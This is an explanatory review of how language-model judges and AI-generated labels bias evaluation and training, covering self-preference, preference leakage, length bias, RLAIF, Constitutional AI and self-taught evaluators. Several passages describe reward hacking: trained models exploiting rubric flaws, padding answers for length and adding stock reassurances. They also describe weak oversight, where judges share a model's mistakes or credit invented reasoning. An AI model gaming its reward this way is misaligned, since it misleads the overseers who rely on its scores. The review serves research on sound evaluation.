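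For GPT-4's summaries, the apparent self-preference reversed. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of winning and other models' inferior summaries about 67%. Results on the other collection were similar. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the finding depends partly on GPT-5's judgements. Still, it removes much of the reason for citing those summaries as evidence that GPT-4 favours itself.

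Another approach compares answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two outside models score answers from twenty others, and paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others'. The pairs were probably less equal than the threshold suggests, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer.

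In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models each repeatedly chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, so their selections contained no writing that could reveal their style. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections over a point higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

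The judge scored selections about 0.4 points higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. A comparison between a teacher and its supervisor should therefore hide who wrote each answer.

Hiding who wrote an answer does not always stop a judge from favouring its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges strict criteria that a program could also check, such as whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 reached the right verdict 97% of the time overall. Even so, the result shows that an objective criterion does not remove self-preference if a model still decides whether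 an answer meets it.

These results don't support a single correction for self-preference, because its size and even its direction depend on the judge and the task. A judge's raw rate of voting for itself is a poor measure of the bias's size or direction.

### Text from related models

Using a different model from the same developer as the judge avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but the judge may still favour text from its relatives. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of open models. Every family judged every pairing of the four, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own text.

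Awuni and colleagues measured family bias by comparing different judges' support for the same answers. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges, a bias of 7.6 points. Qwen's bias was also 7.6 points. Comparing one judge's support for different families' answers mainly reflects answer quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families and Yi the worst. On that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points (62% against 46%), while the Yi judge showed no gap because Yi's weak answers concealed its bias.

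The bias averaged 6.7 points across the four families, enough to move a net win rate by more than 13 points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce it. Much of the bias was associated with predictability. Each judge gave the words of its own family's answers roughly twice the probability it gave the words of other families' answers, and adjusting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%.

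Models from different developers can become relatives when one is trained on the other's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to answer the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, they trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B as students. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

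The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. Let W be the student's win rate with its teacher judging, and V its win rate with the other student's teacher judging. The student's excess is

$$\frac{W - \tfrac12(W+V)}{\tfrac12(W+V)}$$

The score averages this figure over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. In this symmetrical case, the score equals the net win rate that a teacher would give its own student if that student were no better than the other student.

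For the Mistral students trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. For the equivalent Qwen students it was 27.9%. Scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, so leakage does not affect every pair of teachers. It became weaker as the judge became more distant from the model that supplied the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
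|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

These judges did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers. But the answers did carry traces of their teachers, because a small classifier trained for the purpose told three students' answers apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

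Two models can also be alike without any known connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity by how far two models' answers coincide beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

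Nine judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects the models' ability, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A judge that shares a model's mistakes will tend to mark them as correct, so using a judge from another developer solves only part of the problem.

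### Length

A judge's preference for length is easier to isolate, because a researcher can ask one model for longer or shorter answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer 805 instructions under different prompts about length, then judge those answers against its own standard ones. The answers won 22.9% of the time when the prompt asked for concision and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but the result shows how much one line in a prompt can raise the win rate on this kind of test.

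To remove the effect, Dubois and colleagues fitted a model of the judge's verdicts with separate terms for the answering model, the difference in length and the instruction:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{d} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function σ converts a score into a probability, θ is the answering model's advantage, ΔL is the difference in length and d is its typical size. The last term adjusts for how hard instruction x is. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. Setting ΔL to zero gives the model's predicted win rate if both answers had the same length.

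With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for verbose ones. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

### A criterion shared by labeller and judge

The most awkward bias arises when one model both labels the training data and judges the result. Suppose a teacher model favours refusals with long explanations. It will lengthen refusals when it edits them, a corrector trained on those edits will learn to do the same, and the teacher will then rate the corrected refusals as better. This can happen even if the teacher applies the same standard to every author. The gain is real only if readers also want long refusals.

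Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example of such a criterion passing from teacher to student. GPT-4's written verdicts tended to praise qualities typical of its own answers, such as rich information and extensive citations. A small judge trained on those verdicts then favoured vivid, knowledgeable answers even when they were off topic. People chose GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of pairs, while judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose it in 68.6% to 75.9% of the same pairs, depending on the training data.

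Li and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of a shared criterion separately from that of shared wording. In most of their experiments, students learned to imitate a teacher's answers, but in one they learned only from the teachers' choices of the better of two answers. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Since the teachers supplied verdicts but no text, the remaining leakage probably came from their standards. The result covers one type of student and one pair of teachers, and the two methods may differ in how strongly they change a student. It suggests that a shared criterion alone has a modest effect, and that imitating a teacher's text, as a corrector does, can have a much larger one.

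### Which way the bias runs when GPT-4 judges an edit of its own answer

GPT-4 compared its own original answer with the corrector's edit. Plain self-preference would therefore make it favour the original and understate any gain from the edit. The common objection to such results, that GPT-4 was marking its own work, assumes that this bias inflates them.

A judge's preference for related text does not change this. GPT-4's own answer is at least as closely related to GPT-4 as an edit by its student. The leakage experiments compared students of different teachers, so they do not show that a judge prefers its student's text to its own.

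The standard model of pairwise verdicts makes the directions explicit. Let Δq be the true improvement in quality, c the advantage the edit gets from a shared criterion, ℓ its advantage from length, and s the extra credit that the original gets for being closer to the judge's own writing. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{edit})}{P(\text{original})} = \Delta q + c + \ell - s$$

If the edit is no better than the original, the biases c and ℓ add up to 0.6, and the self-preference s is 0.2, the total is 0.4. The judge then picks the edit about 60% of the time, which gives a net win rate of about +20% despite the judge's self-preference. If the edit is instead better by 0.4, s is also 0.4, and c and ℓ are zero, the judge picks each version half the time and the win rate doesn't show the improvement.

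Self-preference therefore cannot explain why GPT-4 favoured the corrector's edits. If the edits were no better, then a criterion the corrector shared with GPT-4, length or some other feature must have outweighed any self-preference. A shared criterion probably helped, because the corrector learned largely from GPT-4's own edits. Length probably helped too, since the edited answers were 61% longer. GPT-4 may also have had little self-preference, since its apparent bias on news summaries reversed under a better control.

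Some judges favour other models' text over their own, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the equal-quality test. For such a judge s is negative, so its bias against its own writing would also inflate the corrector's score. None of these studies compared a teacher's answer with an edit by its student, so the size of each term for GPT-4 is unknown. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not separate the quality term from a bias that always accompanies the edits, as Xu and colleagues showed for elaborate answers.

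### What the remedies leave in

Using an unrelated judge removes self-preference and weakens the preference for related text. It doesn't remove mistakes or preferences that the new judge shares with the teacher, and many small open judges learned from GPT-4's verdicts. Panels of judges help for the same reason, though Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The choice of panel also matters, as Awuni and colleagues report that 18.5% of outcomes changed relative to a panel balanced across families.

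Researchers have also tried to make the same judge fairer. Yang and colleagues had biased judges compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote of the five choices. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Chen and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their stricter control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4's bias towards its students. By adjusting its scores using separate examples, they reduced the gap between its errors in the students' favour and its errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3. Prompting it differently or paraphrasing the answers did not help.

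Length control is a statistical adjustment that removes most, but not all, of what a model can gain by padding. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% as its target length changed. The adjustment also treats useful explanation the same as padding, so it may remove part of the real gain when an edit improves an answer by adding to it. It doesn't correct for a preference for caution, citations or a particular tone that the judge shares with the model.

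Human raters have no stake in which model wrote an answer, but they also tend to favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues explain that the first version of AlpacaEval did not control for length, partly because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Raters also disagree with each other. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two NLP researchers gave the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs. Human ratings can show whether a gain depends on one model's preferences, but detecting small gains takes many ratings.

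An answer key removes all four biases if a program, rather than a model, checks answers against it. But keys are easiest to obtain where the biases do the least damage. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on subjective tasks such as writing. A key can show whether a corrector fixes GPT-4's arithmetic, but not whether the corrector's longer, more careful refusals are better than GPT-4's.

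## Models improved by rewards from their own preferences

A supervisor can also improve a model by scoring its answers rather than editing them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model's choices instead. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In some of their experiments, a model improved, as judged by human raters, using preferences from a model no larger than itself.

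### How RLAIF turns choices into rewards

Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models. For the summarising task, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three sizes they used, on Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They took pairs of summaries from OpenAI's published dataset of human comparisons and replaced the human judgments with a language model's.

The labeller reads a post and two summaries, writes its thoughts on their coherence, accuracy and coverage, and then answers "1" or "2". The researchers record the probability it gives to each number. To offset position bias, they ask again with the summaries swapped and average the two results. If a labeller gives summary A a 10% chance when A comes first and a 90% chance when A comes second, the averaged label is 50%, which shows no preference.

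The reward model, also built from PaLM 2 XS, then learns to give each summary a score $r$ that predicts these labels. If $p$ is the labeller's averaged probability that A is better than B, training minimises

$$-\left[p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\right], \qquad q = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Only differences matter here. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raising every score by the same amount leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

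In the last step, the starting model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\beta)\,r(y \mid x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})\right]$$

The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β was 0.05. This penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. The trained models still added stray full stops and spaces to their summaries, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to raters.

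### What the raters preferred

Raters ranked the answers without ties, so a 68% win rate is a net win rate of +36%. Each row below compares a trained model with its own starting point. The length-adjusted figures are estimates of the win rate if both summaries had been equally long.

| Task and source of the preferences | Trained a reward model? | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, people | yes | 73% | 61% |
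| Summaries, PaLM 2 L (larger) | yes | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2 XS (same size) | yes | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, PaLM 2 XS (same size) | no | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue, the starting model itself | no | 66% | – |

A labeller of the same size was about as useful as a much larger one. The three-point difference was not statistically significant and disappears after adjustment for length. But length accounts for about half of each model's lead. On another dataset, of preferences collected by Stanford, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement after correction for length.

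Lee and colleagues don't count the same-size summary run as strict self-improvement, because the labeller was a version of PaLM 2 XS tuned to follow instructions, while the model that improved was the version tuned on Reddit summaries. They reserve the term for the dialogue run, where the labeller and the starting model were the same model.

That dialogue run used direct RLAIF, a variant that does not train a supervisor. Instead, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each, then rescaled. The run therefore shows that a model can improve by learning from its own prompted judgements. The evidence for a trained supervisor comes from the same-size summary run, whose teacher was closely related to the model it improved.

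The same-size run passes a slightly altered version of the first test, beating the first answer. Raters compared the improved summaries with the starting model's, not with the labeller's. The run also passes the test of an independent measure because people did the rating, although they partly preferred the improved summaries for their length.

It is harder to tell whether the trained model improves on the teacher's own correction, because Lee and colleagues did not compare it with a labeller that revised its summaries or chose the best of several. The reward model did worse in the nearest comparison, where raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from a model trained with the reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that training the reward model lost some of the labeller's judgement, and that the reward model became out of date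 as the summaries it scored grew less like those it had learned from.

### How a poor labeller produced a useful reward

The small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the summaries were swapped, nearly always the second position.

The reward model trained on these labels agreed with people on 66.4% of pairs, almost four points more than the labeller itself. The two were scored on different test sets, so the difference alone does not show that the reward model outperformed its labeller. But the larger labeller scored 78.0%, and the reward model trained on its labels scored lower, at 74.2%. If the reward models' test set were simply easier, that reward model should have benefited too.

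Averaging could explain this pattern, since the small labeller had far more random error to smooth out. But not every form of averaging helps. Lee and colleagues found that averaging verdicts from several samples of the labeller's reasoning reduced its agreement with people. Outside information could also explain the pattern, since the reward models started from the version of PaLM 2 XS that had already learned from human-written summaries, which would have helped most where the labels were worst.

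A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better model. A reward model trained on labels from a simple prompt agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on labels from a more detailed prompt. But reinforcement learning with the less accurate reward model produced the better model.

### Constitutional AI and its human labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had introduced the approach two years earlier in *Constitutional AI* (2022). To make a helpful assistant harmless, they gave it written principles instead of human labels for harm.

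Their method has two stages. In the first, the researchers take an assistant trained on people's preferences to be helpful and give it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The assistant answers each prompt, criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrites the answer. It then repeats the criticism and rewriting with further principles. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

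In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another language model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly selected principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". These choices are used to train a reward model, which then provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

The reward model's training data contained 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the language model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people, so 42% of the labels were human. People also wrote the principles that guided the language model's labelling, but these sixteen sentences contain very little information compared with 180,000 labels. They mostly determined which of its existing standards the model applied.

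Varying the principle from label to label also averaged out the effects of each principle's wording. Bai and colleagues report that this made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle for every label, though they judged this by inspecting its behaviour and give no measurement. Using the labeller's probabilities worked much better than recording only its choice. When the labeller wrote out its reasoning first, it became so confident that the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60% to keep the trained model from giving more extreme answers.

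Crowdworkers found the final model more harmless than the first-stage model, which had learned from the assistant's own rewrites. The reward model therefore improved harmlessness beyond what training on those rewrites had achieved. This is the closest either study comes to passing the test against the teacher's own correction, but the crowdworkers did not compare the final model's responses with the rewrites themselves.

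The final model also beat one trained on human harmlessness labels, but part of its lead may come from a change in what people were asked to value. The people who supplied those labels tended to reward evasive refusals. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that avoided the subject.

Over-trained models became harsh, or added stock reassurances to most replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Such phrases may have scored well in individual replies, but a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot penalise a phrase for being repeated across replies.

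### How developers use model-made labels in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, replacing a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values it wants them to have. Claude uses this document to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions. In its announcement, Anthropic does not state what proportion of labels come from Claude or whether a separate reward model learns from Claude's rankings.

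Elsewhere, the source of the reward depends on the task. According to *RubricCraft* (2026), developers use programs to check answers where possible, and increasingly score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that particular question. One criterion in a medical rubric might be whether the answer mentions a dangerous interaction between two drugs. A rubric splits one vague judgement into several narrow ones, but the model learns to exploit any flaw in it.

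Language models often write the rubrics too. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics. Its reward depends partly on whether its criteria rank two reports in the order people chose, and partly on a model judge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model in training write the criteria for its own rewards.

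### Whether judging is easier than answering

People often find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues note. Whether the same holds for language models depends on the task.

Song and colleagues measured the generation–verification gap, which is the rise in accuracy when only the answers a model judges correct are kept. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and graded each answer once. When models reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the gap ranged from 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points for models with at least 7 billion parameters. For example, 81.7% of Qwen-2 72B's answers were correct, compared with 84.2% of the answers it passed.

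A small gap can still mean that a good share of the errors were removed, so Song and colleagues also divide the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. On this relative measure, Qwen-2 72B's gap was 20%. The relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least for some grading methods.

The researchers also had models grade each other. The gap grew with the size of the grader and shrank with the size of the answering model, whose mistakes became harder to spot as it got larger. A small model supervising a large one is at a disadvantage on both counts, and they warn that its gap may not be positive.

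Most models gained almost nothing from grading their own solutions to small four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B was an exception, as its accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. The researchers tentatively suggest that smaller models had probably seen a good deal of mathematical checking in pretraining but little sudoku checking, so they may not have learned to check sudoku.

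On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model in the Qwen-2 family. Song and colleagues reasoned that checking an answer takes the same factual knowledge as giving it, which a model either has or lacks.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate this account in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed as training continued. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the right answer declined faster than their ability to recognise it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern with real facts. The gap appeared for facts with moderate coverage, such as older basketball scores, but not for those with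 very little or very heavy coverage.

The two studies are compatible, since a broad set of questions can mix facts the model knows well with facts it doesn't know at all. Davidson and colleagues also mostly tested candidate answers that the model hadn't written itself, and a model may find it harder to reject its own wrong answers. Still, their work suggests that a teacher can correctly label some facts that it would get wrong when answering.

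It also identifies one way a model's labels can be worse than its answers. When the researchers replaced a fact with an updated version, models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. Such a teacher would answer correctly but still approve someone else's outdated answer.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

For current models, the order of difficulty can reverse. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the right answers. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, replaced the argument with a circular one or deleted a fact from the question. Nine models that reason at length before answering then graded the solutions.

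All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. GPT-5 recognized only 52% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83%. People solved 81% of an easier set of problems and noticed 75% of the flaws, so the two tasks were close in difficulty for them.

In one example, a solution used invented principles to assert that a collection contained 20 trucks, without deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. When the researchers altered open models' internal activity to make a valid answer look like an invalid one, many verdicts changed. This is good evidence that the answer influenced the grade.

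The same models caught at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They are therefore good at labelling final answers on problems they can solve. But a model that grades by solving the problem again relies on the same ability it used to answer, so its labels will be least reliable on the problems where it needs correcting. Models trained to check each step failed in similar ways.

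### When models revise their own answers

A model's judgments also have to be accurate enough to act on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on a commonsense test fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

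The arithmetic makes revision risky for a good model. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers it fixes and $d$ the share of right answers it spoils. Revision helps only if

$$(1-a)f > a\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{f}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

At 95.5% accuracy, the model has to be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for revision to raise accuracy. This helps explain why Song and colleagues found a positive gap on the same kind of problem. Their models chose among many existing answers instead of rewriting them, so a weak preference for the right ones was enough.

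Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to using an answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, and without it, accuracy fell slightly. Another gain came from a weak first prompt in an earlier study, where revision had raised the score from 44% to 67% on a task that required writing sentences containing given words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

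Later work has qualified the conclusion but not overturned it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task, and that models may do better where they can check an answer against explicit requirements. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people and found that on objective tasks, a model asked to revise its answer mostly behaves as if it were answering from scratch.

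Some of the failure comes from how developers prompt and train models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding the word "Wait" can lead a model to correct errors it would otherwise leave, and that the training data contained few examples of correction. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, as in SCoRe and S²R, two methods described in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). If the reward for such training comes from an answer key, the improvement rests on information from outside the model, even though the model later revises without help.

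### Where AI labels were poor, and what splitting the task added

Rewards based on poor judgements can make a model worse. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label answers in Chinese and English, then trained another model by RLAIF. Human raters preferred the trained model's answers in comparisons, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The answers had improved in style but become less correct.

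The accuracy of the labels explains this result. When ChatGPT, the labeller, picked a winner from a pair of answers, it agreed with human checkers 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics problems and 48% on multiple-choice questions. It was no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, and it tended to favour detailed, attractive answers whether or not they were right.

Li and colleagues then split the labelling of mathematics and multiple-choice questions into steps. ChatGPT first extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the standard answer. Correct responses ranked above incorrect ones, and incorrect ones counted as tied. ChatGPT then compared the reasoning of the correct responses only. Its accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice, and labelling costs rose by about a tenth.

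With these labels and some extra training on harmful prompts, satisfaction rose by 2.08 points instead of falling. The test had 240 prompts, so if each received one verdict, the fall amounted to 11 answers and the rise to only five. The change in label accuracy is much stronger evidence than the change in satisfaction.

Splitting the task was only part of the change, because the labels also relied on standard answers. Extracting a final answer and comparing it with a key is much easier than deciding which of two solutions is right. Without a key, changes to the labelling procedure have brought smaller gains. The best of Lee and colleagues' prompts, some of which asked for reasoning first, raised agreement with people by 1.3 to 2.7 points over a plain prompt. Song and colleagues had models grade answers in three ways and kept only those that passed all three. This increased Qwen-2 72B's gap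 on GSM8K from 2.5 points, with the best single method, to 3.7.

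## Judges and critics trained on their own filtered verdicts

Most requests have no standard answer to check a model's labels against, but a developer can still know which of two answers is better by making one worse on purpose. The developer can then ask a model to judge such pairs and train it only on its correct verdicts. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* to train a judge without any human verdicts.

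### Pairs with a known verdict

Wang and colleagues at Meta chose 20,582 requests that people had typed to chatbots and that seemed to need reasoning. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, answered each one, then wrote a similar but different request and answered that one well. For example, if a user asked how to sort a list of names by surname, Mixtral might change the request to sorting by first name and write clear instructions for that. Those instructions read well but don't do what the user originally asked, so the researchers could mark them as the worse answer without anyone comparing the two.

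The judge reads the request and both answers in random order, without being told which request each answer was written for. It writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict 15 times for each pair. The researchers keep one random attempt from those that picked the known winner, and drop the pair if none did. They then fine-tune Llama3-70B-Instruct on the kept attempts. Mixtral writes the answers and the first round of verdicts. In later rounds, the latest Llama judge writes the verdicts, but each round of training restarts from the original Llama.

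The next table gives the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test made of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For comparison, Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to the same Llama model but replaced the constructed pairs with HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations.

| Round | Constructed pairs | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4% | 75.4% |
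| 1 | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 88.3% | – |

Wang and colleagues compare 88.3% after five rounds of training on constructed pairs with 85.6% after one round on human labels. When both methods had the same number of rounds, human labels led by 1.7 points after the first round, and the two then stayed within a point of each other. The constructed pairs were about as useful as human labels and much cheaper.

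The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on difficult chat questions and from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning, even though all the training requests came from that category. On easy chat questions it fell from 97.6% to 96.6%, and the researchers suggest this may be because the training requests were harder. This pattern fits the training pairs, which train the judge to notice when a fluent answer misses the request. On MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbots' ordinary answers, the judge's agreement with them rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The finished judge still had a position bias on RewardBench, where it was right 91.1% of the time when the better answer came second and 85.5% when it came first.

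The first round used answers and verdicts from Mixtral, so this is not purely a case of a model learning from itself. When Wang and colleagues ran that round with Llama writing both the answers and the verdicts, the trained judge reached 81.4%, a gain of six points compared with 8.5 when Mixtral was used.

The result set a record in 2024 for judges that write out their reasoning, but other methods have since surpassed it. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that developers now mostly train judges by reinforcement learning. The judge still writes its reasoning and a verdict, and it earns a reward when the verdict matches a known label. Wang and colleagues discarded wrong verdicts, whereas this training also makes the judge less likely to produce them. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers,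 turned requests with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with known labels. Its judges learned to write their own reference answer and compare the two candidates against it.

### What the filter adds

Suppose a judge gives one verdict on each of 1,000 constructed pairs and gets 300 wrong. Training on all 1,000 verdicts would teach the judge its own mistakes. If the developer drops every verdict that disagrees with the answer known from how the pair was constructed, only the 700 correct verdicts remain. The judge wrote all 700, but it could not have picked them out by itself.

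The information argument allows this because the filter adds information that the judge doesn't have. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, learning whether a particular verdict was right provides about 0.88 bits. Over 20,582 pairs, known verdicts can supply at most 20,582 bits, or roughly 2.6 kilobytes. That is much smaller than the text of the training data, but all of it concerns the decision that the judge gets wrong. This information comes from a record of which request each answer was written for, together with the researchers' assumption that an answer to a different request is worse. No such record exists when the judge later compares two ordinary answers.

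The assumption sometimes fails. The altered request may be so close to the original that both answers are equally good, or the answer to it may happen to be the better one. If a share $c$ of the constructed labels is right and the judge is right with probability $a$, independently of the construction, the share of right verdicts among those that pass is

$$\frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)(1-a)}$$

If 95% of the labels are right and the judge is right 70% of the time, the filter keeps 665 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones out of 1,000, so the training data are 97.8% right. The judge partly corrects the constructed labels in this case, because it disagrees with most of the wrong ones and the filter removes those pairs.

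Repeated attempts remove that protection. If the judge's errors are random, it will almost always agree with the constructed label at least once in 15 tries, even if the label is wrong.

| Constructed labels that are right | Training data right, one attempt per pair | Training data right, 15 attempts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 90.3% | 80.1% |

When the judge gets 15 attempts to match each label, the training data are only as good as the labels assigned when the pairs were constructed, and every mislabelled pair includes an argument for the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues print a training example that comes close to this. A user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers correctly calculate 35% by the same method. The judge scores them equally on four criteria, then prefers one because it uses the phrase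 "percentage difference" instead of "percentage calculation". A judge that chooses at random between such answers will almost always match the label within 15 attempts, so near-ties enter the training data with made-up reasons. Enough of them could teach a judge to invent distinctions.

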